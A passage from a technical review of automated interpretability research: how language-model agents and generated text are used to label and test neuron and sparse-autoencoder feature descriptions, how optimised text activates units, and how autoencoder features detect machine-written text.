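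The tools sometimes fail in ways that could mislead the agent. The generator may draw a flag when asked for a flagpole without one, and the editing model sometimes removes the wrong object or changes too much of the picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore tell MAIA to request replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of the bow tie. They still recommend human supervision because the agent tends to look for confirmation and to draw conclusions from a few images.

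*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises both Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA for focusing on strongly activating samples, since a unit may have no well-defined function to describe. The objection applies more to Describe-and-Dissect, whose candidates all come from such samples, than to MAIA, which can test anything it can describe in a prompt. Other researchers have since applied the approach to new kinds of unit. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a MAIA agent up to 25 rounds to label a sparse autoencoder feature. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) generates images from descriptions of neurons in the monkey visual cortex and tests the images on a computer model of those neurons rather than on the animals.

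### An agent that checks its own label

MAIA stops once it judges its description adequate. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) adds a test at that point. Its agent, SAIA, studies a classifier's output score rather than a hidden unit, to find attributes that the score depends on, such as a classroom background when the classifier is meant to detect teachers. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. Both sets contain the target object, but only the first contains the attribute. If the two sets' scores are too similar, SAIA studies the failures and starts another round. Most runs end after two to four rounds.

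Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers with a known dependence built in. SAIA's descriptions predicted the classifiers' scores better with each round, and better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools. Some of this improvement is almost guaranteed, because the measure uses ten high and ten low generated images, as SAIA's own stopping rule does. SAIA's advantage was smaller when the descriptions were compared with the true answer, which is a more independent test. GPT-4 judged SAIA's description to be closer than the MAIA-style agent's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

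The largest gains came from classifiers that depend on two attributes. The MAIA-style agent never found both attributes. SAIA found both for four of the five classifiers that required both, such as one for benches that are wooden and on a beach, but for only one of the five where either attribute was enough. Li and colleagues think the agent probably stops once it has found one attribute. The self-test does little to prevent this because it builds its images from the label. If the label is "wooden benches", the low-scoring set needs benches of some other material, but the label gives no reason to put a metal one on a beach.

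## How are explanations of language-model units tested with generated text?

Text that fits a label is easier to obtain than photographs that do. The first large test of labels for a language model used only passages from a corpus. Tests with generated text followed in the same year and revealed many errors in labels that had scored very well on the corpus.

### Predicting activations on corpus text

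Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 score its own labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the scoring has three steps:

1. Take ten passages from GPT-2 XL's training data. Five contain the tokens that activate the neuron most, and five are random.
2. Give GPT-4 the label and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token.
3. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

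Bills and colleagues took a score above 0.8 as a sign that the label accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on the inputs that activate it most strongly. About 1,700 labels, or 0.6% of the total, reached 0.8.

The method tests a label on the kind of text the network was trained on, so no one has to write new text. But the choice of passages limits which mistakes the test can reveal.

### Testing the best labels with written sentences

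Huang and colleagues drew 300 labels at random from the 1,700, so they tested only labels that GPT-4 had rated highly. For each neuron they built two sets of sentences:

- To find fitting inputs that don't activate the neuron, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the label, and then had it write a sentence around each one.
- To find activating inputs that don't fit the label, they searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fits.

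The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. Most mistakes involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token. They checked those labels with a program instead, and left out faulty and ambiguous sentences.

The labels had an average recall of 0.64 and an average precision of 0.50. In other words, about a third of the fitting words failed to activate the neuron, and half of the strings that did activate it didn't fit the label. Recall was higher for labels about the form of a word, such as its spelling, than for the others (0.78 against 0.62). To get a single number, Huang and colleagues used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

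$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The average F1 was 0.56. When they paired labels with random neurons instead, it was 0.00, so the labels are far from arbitrary.

Precision is calculated from both sets of sentences, so it depends on how many activating strings that don't fit the label the corpus search adds. Suppose 13 of the 20 generated words activate the neuron and the search adds 13 such strings. Precision is then 13/26, or 0.50. If the search had added 26, it would have been 0.33. So 0.50 doesn't measure how often the label is right when the neuron activates in ordinary text. A threshold above zero for counting a neuron as active might also have excluded some of the errors.

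They then tested whether several neurons with similar labels would predict better together. A linear probe combined the neurons' activations into one prediction, with a weight for each neuron learned from extra sentences.

| Neurons combined | F1, neurons with similar labels | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
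| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

When the probe uses 16 neurons, choosing them by their labels improves F1 by only 0.04, because the probe can extract the concept from almost any 16 neurons.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the labels' wording. One label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it's unclear whether a question mark fits. Another, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings, and more than 30% of the labels that Bills and colleagues produced contain the phrase "related to". Whoever writes the test sentences has to choose an interpretation, and the label's recall depends on that choice.

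### What the high corpus scores had concealed

Among the 300 labels, which all had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, the score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. This suggests that a label with a score of 0.95 deserves no more trust than one with 0.82, though the score might still separate good labels from terrible ones over a wider range.

An explanation can score highly despite so many errors because ten passages rarely contain the text it gets wrong. This applies both to words that should activate the neuron but don't, as in the earlier "2001" example, and to words that activate it but shouldn't. For example, Huang and colleagues examined a neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They took sentences such as one about a pandemic's negligible effect on the economy and replaced the adjective with its opposite, in this case "drastic". The neuron's activations had a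 similar distribution on the opposites, so it responds to changes of any size. They found antonyms among the errors for at least 6 of the 100 labels they inspected by hand. More often, a neuron activated on something coherent but unrelated to its label.

The "days of the week" neuron also activated consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and the days it missed did not come after "on". The preposition doesn't fully explain the neuron's behavior, because it did activate on "every Wednesday evening". In ordinary text, "on" comes before the names of days so often that a handful of corpus passages would rarely show whether the neuron was responding to the day alone or also to the "on" before it. GPT-3.5 revealed the difference by placing the days in different positions.

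### Does the network use what the label describes?

A neuron can respond to years without the network relying on it to handle years. To test for this, Huang and colleagues used prompts whose correct continuation depends on the concept, such as "The year after 2023 is". They ran the network on the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023, recorded the neuron's activation, and inserted that value while the network processed the original prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. In their notation, the test requires

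$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where *b* is the original prompt, *s* the other prompt, *z* the activation of neuron *a* on *s*, and *τ* reads off the network's answer.

They covered six concepts with two tasks each. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each task they used 256 pairs of prompts and swapped the values of a growing share of the neurons. They chose the neurons at random, by the GPT-4 score of labels that mention the concept, or by how selectively the neurons had activated on the concept in the test prompts.

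On most tasks, the neurons chosen by their labels had about the same effect as random ones. Only the labels about numbers did better than chance. Neurons chosen by their measured activations had a much larger effect in every case. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that responded most selectively produced about 80% of the total effect. Swapping a single neuron did not change the answer on any task tested.

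A perfectly accurate label could fail this test. If a neuron activates equally on every year, the label "years" is accurate, but replacing the neuron's activation on 2000 with its activation on 2023 changes nothing because the two are the same. The test measures whether a neuron's activation differs among the inputs its label describes. But this can't fully explain the labels' failure. Neurons that did respond to the concept had large effects in the same test, so labels that reliably identified such neurons should have beaten random selection.

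### Five sentences that fit and five that don't

The written sentences of 2023 were part of an audit of one labelling method. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, turned the idea into a quick routine test. They give a label to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and have it write five sentences that should activate the unit and five neutral ones. They take the unit's highest activation in each sentence, and the label passes if the average is higher for the activating sentences:

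$$\bar{m}_{\text{activating}} > \bar{m}_{\text{neutral}}$$

The instructions make this test easy to pass. Gemini must choose examples it is confident about, use the label's words and interpret the label literally, while the neutral sentences must be unrelated to the label. A label passes with a recall of only 0.2 if one of the five example sentences activates the unit and no neutral sentence does. The "days of the week" label would almost certainly pass.

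Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied the test to over 12,000 units in four language models, and compared several ways of writing labels. The usual way starts from the passages that activate the unit most. VocabProj instead starts from the words that the unit promotes in the model's output, calculated from the network's weights, while TokenChange amplifies the unit and records which words become more likely. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed. (MLP layers are the ones that contain the neurons, and the residual stream is the running total that each layer reads and adds to.)

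| Units | Activating passages | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, autoencoder features in MLP layers | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 |
| GPT-2 small, autoencoder features in the residual stream | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 |
| GPT-2 small, autoencoder features in MLP layers | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 50.2 |

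The pass rule favors neurons over sparse autoencoder features, so the higher pass rate for neurons doesn't necessarily mean their labels are better. A neuron nearly always has some activation, so even a useless label should pass about half the time by luck. An autoencoder feature is usually at exactly zero, so with a useless label both averages will often be zero, and the label fails because neither is higher. The 71% pass rate for neurons is therefore closer to chance than it looks, while the 40% rate for features may be well above chance.

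The combined labels probably also benefit from being longer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer label gives the writer more chances to include at least one word that activates the unit. In a test that also measured precision, the unnecessary parts of the label would count against it.

Six graduate students independently judged how well labels from three methods described 100 features of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. Their ranking of the methods broadly agreed with the automatic test. However, the students compared the labels with passages that activate each feature, and the researchers acknowledge that one method used those same passages to generate its labels.

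Generated text can also activate units that a corpus does not. Neuronpedia, a website that collects features and their labels, listed some Gemma-2 features as "dead" because no passage in its dataset had activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 of these with sentences that Gemini wrote from VocabProj and TokenChange labels, and with random combinations of the words behind those labels. At least one prompt worked for 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but for only 9% of those in MLP layers. Most successes came from a single word placed after the beginning-of-text marker, and only 12% came from Gemini's sentences.

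### Grading labels with many controls

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) adapts CoSy to text, replacing the pass mark with a graded score. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes ten long texts that include what the label describes. The controls are 1,000 random entries from Cosmopedia, a dataset of machine-written text, so both sets are synthetic, whereas CoSy compares synthetic inputs with natural controls. The method averages the unit's activation over all the tokens in each text, then computes the same two scores as CoSy, the AUC and the MAD.

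The PRISM labelling method gives each unit five labels. It collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the unit's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has Gemini label each group. The benchmark covers about 60 units in each of four models and compares PRISM's labels with those of Bills and colleagues and of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The table gives the average AUC.

| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Bills and colleagues | Gur-Arieh and colleagues |
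|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 | – |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | – | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small, autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | – | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2, autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 | – | 0.58 |

The best-of-five column chooses the best label using the same score that it reports, which raises the result. Wrong labels, taken from other units in GPT-2 XL, had an average AUC of 0.52, about chance level, but the best of five wrong labels reached 0.65, as high as the single labels of Bills and colleagues. PRISM's best-of-five score of 0.85 is well above 0.65, so at least one of its five labels usually describes something that activates the neuron. But a typical PRISM label is about as good as a typical label from 2023.

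In the same benchmark, labels were worse when they came from weaker activations. On GPT-2 XL, labels written from passages in the top quarter of a neuron's activations had a best-of-five AUC of 0.85, the same as labels from the top 1%. For the bottom quarter, the AUC was 0.69, hardly better than for the wrong labels.

Autoencoder features also score poorly here, which *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* treats as further evidence against the claim that sparse autoencoders make networks easier to interpret. The scoring could explain part of this result. Averaging over hundreds of tokens dilutes a feature that activates on only one or two of them. Ties may also lower the scores, because the printed AUC formula gives no credit when a generated text and a control have the same activation, which will be common if the feature is often at zero for both. For example, if a feature activates on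 40% of the texts that fit its label and on 10% of the controls, at similar strengths, the AUC is 0.65 if each tie counts as half but 0.38 if ties count as nothing. The Gemma-2 features average 0.43, below chance, which would make sense if the code follows the printed formula. The average MAD for the same labels is well above zero, at 2.98, but it varies so much between features that a few could be responsible.

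### The same label on generated and natural text

Puri and colleagues score each label on both kinds of text, which makes it possible to see where the two disagree. In their FADE framework, the score on generated text is called Clarity. GPT-4o mini receives 15 requests for sequences that express the label's concept, and the prompt encourages variety in style, length and structure, and even typing errors. Unlike Gemini in the pass-or-fail test, the model doesn't have to use the label's own words. The controls are all the sentences in the evaluation dataset, about 5.4 million from a large public collection called the Pile. Clarity rescales the AUC so that chance is 0:

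$$\text{Clarity} = \lvert 2 \cdot \text{AUC} - 1 \rvert$$

AUCs of 0.75 and 0.25 both give a Clarity of 0.5 because the formula takes an absolute value, so a label also scores well if its inputs reliably lower the unit's activation.

For the natural text, GPT-4o mini rates 500 sentences from the same dataset, of which 50 come from the unit's strongest activations and 450 from lower ranges. It marks each sentence as expressing the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the researchers discard the "partly" group. Responsiveness then applies the formula for Clarity to the sentences that remain. Purity measures whether the strongest activations are exclusive to the concept, using average precision:

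$$\text{Purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1}) \, p_j$$

Here *p_j* and *r_j* are the precision and recall when only the *j* most activating sentences count as active. If only two sentences fit the explanation, and they rank first and third by activation, Purity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83.

The table shows averages for 1,000 units from layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B or of its two sparse autoencoders, which have about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

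| Units and source of labels | Clarity (generated) | Responsiveness (natural) | Purity (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 16,000 features, Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 65,000 features, Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 16,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 65,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

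The same labels score better on generated and natural text. The labels by Puri and colleagues beat Neuronpedia's on every measure. GPT-4o's labels scored higher than those of the very small Llama-3.2-1B on both generated text (0.61 against 0.39) and natural text (0.80 against 0.56 for Responsiveness). Of the four Gemma-2 layers tested, layer 20 scored highest and layer 12 lowest on both kinds of text.

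Neurons have higher Clarity, but the smaller autoencoder's features have higher Responsiveness and Purity. Many features scored low on generated text but moderately or very well on natural text. Puri and colleagues think that these features respond to something narrow, and that their labels are close but not precise enough to generate text from. The larger autoencoder presumably divides concepts even more finely, which would explain why its labels' scores drop more on Clarity than on the other measures.

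### A label that passes on one kind of text and fails on the other

Feature 475 in one of the Gemma-2 autoencoders has a label about the frequent presence of the token "self" in object-oriented programming, where code often uses "self" to refer to the object it belongs to. On natural text, the label has a Responsiveness of 0.93 and a Purity of 0.81. Its Clarity is low. The feature activates on only some instances of "self", and the label doesn't specify which, so a model that writes code from the label can't target them.

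The corpus of natural text also contains instances of "self" that don't activate the feature, but they don't lower the score there, possibly because of how the method picks sentences for rating. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand contains "self" and that the feature activates on a tenth of those. The 50 sentences from the top of the activation range will then all contain "self", and we would expect less than one more among the other 450. Almost every "self" sentence that GPT-4o mini rates therefore activates the feature, and Responsiveness is close to 1. Generated sentences aren't selected by activation, so if a tenth of them activate the feature, the AUC is about 0.55 and Clarity about 0.1.

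These proportions are invented, but the bias would affect any label that is too broad. Another feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" and has the label "belt". A model that writes from the label will probably describe leather belts and seat belts, which don't activate the feature. But the natural sentences that activate it all contain the word "belt", so a rater will agree that they fit the label. Responsiveness is useful for checking that strong activations go with the concept, but it is a poor guide to recall, which generated text measures better here.

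Labels that are too narrow cause the opposite disagreement. For a neuron in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, the research lab Transluce produced a label about names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". The label does well on Clarity, because sentences with these names activate the neuron. It also does well on Responsiveness, and it scored 0.77 on a corpus test like that of Bills and colleagues. But its Purity is close to zero, because the neuron also activates on the word "is" in certain contexts and on some patterns in code. Sentences written from the label would not reveal these other activations.

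Puri and colleagues prefer their own label for this neuron, "Presence and significance of the word 'is'", which has lower Clarity and Responsiveness but much higher Purity. Its Purity may be higher partly because "is" is a common word, since a concept that appears in many of the rated sentences gets a higher average precision even from a random ranking. Neither label covers everything the neuron does.

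Other neurons had the same problem. Puri and colleagues took the 10% of Transluce's labels that scored highest on the corpus test. These labels had only slightly better Clarity and Responsiveness than a random selection, and worse Purity. Transluce had trained its labelling model on labels that scored well on the corpus test, which may have encouraged this kind of mistake.

Tests on natural text can also fail. Puri and colleagues split the passages in their dataset into sentences, which removed the line breaks. Some features respond to line breaks, and the labelling model, given only unrelated sentences, labelled one of these features "mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". A test on the same dataset can't reveal this error, because the line breaks are gone. Raters also make mistakes. GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the sentences that GPT-4o judged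 not to express a concept and 79% of those it judged to express it clearly, but on only 45% of those it judged to express it partially, which is a good reason to discard the partial cases.

### Choosing a label by its effect on written text

Generated text can help to choose a label as well as to grade one. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, did this before any of the tests above except that of Bills and colleagues, which appeared in the same month. Their method, SASC (Summarize and Score), works on anything that turns text into a number:

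1. Run every three-word sequence in a corpus through the unit, and pick 30 at random from the 50 that activate it most.
2. Have GPT-3 summarise these into five candidate labels.
3. For each candidate, have GPT-3 write ten sentences that fit and ten that don't.
4. Keep the candidate with the largest gap in average activation between the two groups.

The gap is the candidate's score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{Text}^+) - f(\text{Text}^-)\big]}{\sigma_f}$$

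where *f* is the unit's activation and *σ_f* its standard deviation over the corpus. A score of 1 means that fitting sentences raise the activation by one standard deviation.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on 54 artificial units with known labels, such as "sports". They counted the method's label as correct if it meant essentially the same as the known one.

| Setting | First summary only | Chosen with written sentences |
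|---|---|---|
| Corpus that suits the unit | 75% | 88% |
| Corpus on another subject | 54% | 67% |
| Noise added while finding the top sequences | 46% | 68% |

The written sentences helped in every setting, and they helped most where noise had corrupted the evidence from the corpus. The noise affected only the search for top sequences, not the scoring, so this setting shows the scoring step at its best. Using a smaller open model to write the sentences only lowered accuracy in the first setting from 88% to 85%.

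Real units are probably harder than artificial ones, because each artificial unit measures how close a text's meaning is to a key phrase, so almost any sentence on the subject will activate it. An artificial unit also responds to only one concept and has no hidden condition, such as activating on a day of the week only when "on" comes before it.

Singh and colleagues also labelled units from BERT, an older language model, and compared 31 of their labels with ones that people had written for an earlier study. SASC's label scored higher in 61% of cases, and its labels averaged 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for the human labels. The comparison favours SASC because SASC picked its labels by the same score, as with PRISM's best of five. Some of the human labels are also hard to write sentences from, such as "repetitive structure detector", for which SASC proposed "versions or translations".

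SASC tests its five candidate summaries but never revises them, so if all five are wrong, it can only return the least inaccurate one. GPT-4's revision of labels using counterexamples is closer to what MAIA does with images. Revising the label of the "days of the week" neuron this way would need sentences that keep the day but change the word before it, and sentences that put other words after "on". A model that only wrote more sentences about days might find that the word before the day matters, but its sentences would not test phrases such as "on Google".

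## What changes when the inputs are text instead of images?

Most comparisons of natural with optimised inputs come from vision, and text differs from images in ways that could change the results. A search can adjust a pixel's value gradually, but it has to replace one word with another. Language models write with the same words as people, so machine-written text has no obvious equivalent of the visible distortions in a synthetic image. People also can't take in nine passages at a glance, as they can nine photographs.

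### Searching for text that activates a unit

Activation maximization changes every pixel slightly at each step. Bäuerle and Wexler (2018), in *What does BERT dream of?*, point out that a pixel can shift gradually from green to red, but there are no intermediate values between the words "green" and "red". Their attempt to optimize inputs for BERT worked less well than they had hoped.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else with it, and these numbers can be changed gradually. But the embedding that most activates a unit rarely belongs to a real word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, optimised embeddings directly and compared each result with the nearest real word. The average cosine similarity was 0.24, where 1 would mean that the two point in the same direction. The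 text made from those nearest words activated the units less strongly than phrases from a corpus did.

Their better method searches over blends of words. Each position in the input holds a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, and the search adjusts the weights. The danger is that it settles on an even mixture of many words, which doesn't correspond to any text. A technique called Gumbel-softmax prevents this by adding random noise to the weights and gradually sharpening them:

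$$p_v = \frac{\exp\big((\log w_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\log w_u + g_u)/\tau\big)}$$

Here *w_v* is the weight of word *v* at one position, *g_v* is the noise, and *τ* is a temperature that falls during the search. Without the noise, three words with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 keep those weights at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the first word has more than 99% of the total, so the mixture is practically a single word.

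Poerner and colleagues optimised text to activate neurons in Imaginet, a small model of image captions. One half of Imaginet predicts the next word, and the other half predicts what the described scene looks like. Only one of the four methods they compared, Gumbel-softmax, activated the neurons more than the best corpus phrases did.

The optimised phrases also revealed things that the corpus did not. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the best corpus phrase, "finish line at a horse", produced an activation of 9.45. The optimised phrase reached 13.32 by mixing words about horses with words about motorcycles. In the half that predicts the scene, optimised phrases rarely contained function words such as "a" or "in", which suggests that this half does not respond to them. A corpus can hardly show this, since almost every real caption contains function words. Olah and colleagues made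 the same argument about birds and branches.

*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) applied activation maximization to single BERT neurons, using one-word inputs. This simplifies the search, but it can't reveal a neuron that depends on the neighbouring words, like the one that activated on days of the week only in some positions.

### Swapping one token at a time

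Newer methods keep real tokens throughout. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding prompts that make a model misbehave. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

where *f(t)* is the unit's activation on a text *t* of *n* tokens. *H* is the cross-entropy, which is high when a token is improbable given the ones before it, according to a language model *m*. The formula has the same form as the one for images, with improbable wording as the thing to penalise instead of unnatural pixels.

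The search works like this:

1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens, each with its own value of λ.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much every possible token would help at every position, and keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, and swap one token in each copy for a promising one.
4. Run all the copies through the network and keep the best one for each λ.
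5. Repeat this 300 times. Every 30 rounds, throw away all the texts but one, which helps the search to escape from dead ends.

The result is a series of texts, from fairly fluent ones that activate the unit moderately to gibberish that activates it very strongly. The user then decides how much fluency to give up.

For images, the gradient gives the exact effect of a tiny pixel change on the activation. For text, it gives only a poor estimate of the effect of replacing a whole token. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) examined the swaps that raised a unit's activation during GCG searches. These swaps were spread almost evenly over the range of gradient estimates the searches sampled from, although the swaps estimated to be best accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

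The search also gets stuck easily. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron of the language model Pythia-12B, with different random starts, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. In small image networks, Erhan and colleagues found that most random starts led to roughly the same pattern. So if optimised text activates a unit only weakly, the search may have missed text that activates it more strongly, and one run is not enough to find out what the unit responds to.

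ADAPT, Cardoso and colleagues' method for finding texts that strongly activate a feature, builds its starting texts from tokens that the language model predicts. It then improves several groups of texts separately so that an early high-scoring text doesn't displace the others. On 486 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70% of the features and a higher activation than EPO for 79%.

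### Does optimised text beat the best corpus passages?

Optimised text usually activates a unit more strongly than corpus text does, but how much more depends on how natural the text has to be. Thompson and colleagues ran their optimisation 60 times on a neuron that responds to phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example" and "i.e.". They compared the optimised texts with the 64 passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile that activated the neuron most strongly. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average of 3.7 for corpus text of the same length, the optimised texts had activations that were higher by 1 to 1.5.

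The search also found that the neuron responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "ie for example". A very large corpus might contain the misspelling, but researchers would be unlikely to come across the odd combinations.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *ContextBench*, using 205 features from sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested text written by GPT-4o, which they gave each feature's Neuronpedia label and the corpus passages that activated the feature most, and asked for text that would activate it strongly. To exclude gibberish and repetition, they counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

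| Source of the text | Features on which it beats the strongest corpus passage |
|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% |
| EPO with suggestions from GPT-4o | 94.9% |
| EPO with a second model rewriting the less important tokens | 96.9% |
| GCG, no penalty for improbable text | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, from the label and corpus passages | 17.3% |

Despite the 17% for GPT-4o, its sentences can still be useful for testing labels, because recall only requires a sentence to activate the feature clearly, not to beat the strongest passage in a corpus. But some of GPT-4o's failures came from bad labels. One feature responds mostly to the number "1", which isn't clear from its Neuronpedia label, so GPT-4o's text missed it. EPO found text that activated the feature strongly. For another feature, the corpus passages suggested recent celebrities, but EPO reached higher activations with famous people from the past.

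The cross-entropy limit of 9 is high. In the Pile passages that Thompson and colleagues measured, the standard deviation was 1.1, so a text with a cross-entropy of 9 would be almost five standard deviations above average. Graham and colleagues based their range on text written by people and used different models and text lengths, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Even so, some of the winning texts may look much stranger than anything in a corpus.

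A stricter limit on cross-entropy can remove optimised text's advantage over natural text. Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and looked for text that produced activity aligned with them. With no limit on cross-entropy, optimised text did best. With a limit of 6, the best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile did slightly better than the optimised ones. This result may not apply to features, because random directions aren't units and there is no reason to expect a network to respond to them consistently.

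The size of the corpus matters too, since a larger one contains passages that activate features more strongly. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, found texts that activated GPT-2 features more strongly than any passage in their dataset. That dataset had 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3 million tokens, so its highest activations are much easier to exceed than those in the 500 million tokens that Thompson and colleagues searched.

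The studies' results appear to conflict on which search is best. GCG beat EPO on 63% of the features that Cardoso and colleagues tested, while EPO beat GCG on 92% of those that Graham and colleagues tested. Most of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Graham and colleagues excluded text outside their fluency range, which removes most of what GCG produces. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when comparing activations. They also took the best of six separate GCG runs, while the six texts in an EPO run compete with each other and tend to become variations on a single text.

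### Can people read the results?

Three raters, one of whom co-wrote *ADAPT*, judged optimised texts for 60 features. For each feature, they saw a description, the corpus passages that most strongly activated the feature, and three texts in random order, one each from GCG, GCG with a penalty for improbable text, and ADAPT. They rated each text from 1 (no recognisable pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the passages).

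ADAPT's texts got significantly higher ratings than the others. Among GCG's texts, those with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645. The penalty left the ratings about the same, and in a separate test, stronger penalties led to lower activations.

This is surprising because, with images, a search without regularization produces noise that people can't interpret. A likely reason is that even a gibberish prompt consists of real words and pieces of words, which can have meaning on their own, while a single pixel doesn't. If a feature responds to magnets and the prompt contains "magnetism" among a jumble of other tokens, a reader can still pick out that word.

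The ratings don't show that people could have worked out the pattern on their own, because the raters had already read the description. A rating of 3 meant that the pattern was understandable with help but not from the optimised text alone. The corpus passages also served as the standard, much as photographs did in the matching task in *VITAL*, so a text that correctly revealed something missing from those passages could have received a lower rating for it.

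Optimised text, like optimised images, doesn't show what activates a neuron more weakly. The "example" neuron's activations above 5 come mainly from example phrases, but many unrelated texts activate it up to that level, and someone who saw only the optimised texts would miss them.

### Do units respond differently to machine-written text?

Some sparse autoencoder features respond differently enough to human-written and machine-written text to distinguish the two. The best evidence comes from research on detecting machine-written text.

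Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the features of Gemma-2-2B on a large collection of texts by people and many language models. They summed each feature's activation over the tokens of each text and trained a classifier on the totals. They also tried to classify texts with one feature at a time, and found two in layer 16 that worked across many subjects and models.

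They interpreted the most important features by reading texts that activate them. They also amplified features while the model was writing and had GPT-4o describe how the text changed. Five especially reliable features corresponded to excessive complexity, assertive claims, wordy introductions, repetition and formality. The repetition feature identified text by GPT-3.5 and later OpenAI models almost perfectly.

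No feature responded to machine authorship itself. The two general features did worse than chance on text from some older models, and human and machine versions were harder to tell apart for scientific abstracts than for texts on finance or medicine. Student essays and restaurant reviews were among the hardest cases because the prompts had led the models to write more like people. The difference between human and machine text therefore depends on the model and the prompt.

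Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained classifiers on 610,000 documents from the same collection. They used existing autoencoders for four layers of Gemma-2-2B and took each feature's highest activation in each document. For comparison, they trained one detector on grammar and punctuation statistics and another by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B. In the table, the AUC is the probability that a detector scores a machine-written text higher than a human-written one.

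| Test documents | Grammar and punctuation | Fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B | Autoencoder features | Well-labelled features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| First new set | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Second new set | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| RAID, a separate benchmark | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The features distinguish the two kinds of text better than grammar and punctuation do, and on new data they also outperform the fine-tuned detector. The last column shows that the difference also appears when we use only features with accurate labels, meaning labels that let a language model predict the features' activations well.

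Some apparent differences come from how a dataset was built. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that separates human text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, although it activates mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a feature that detects full stops could look like one that detects machine writing.

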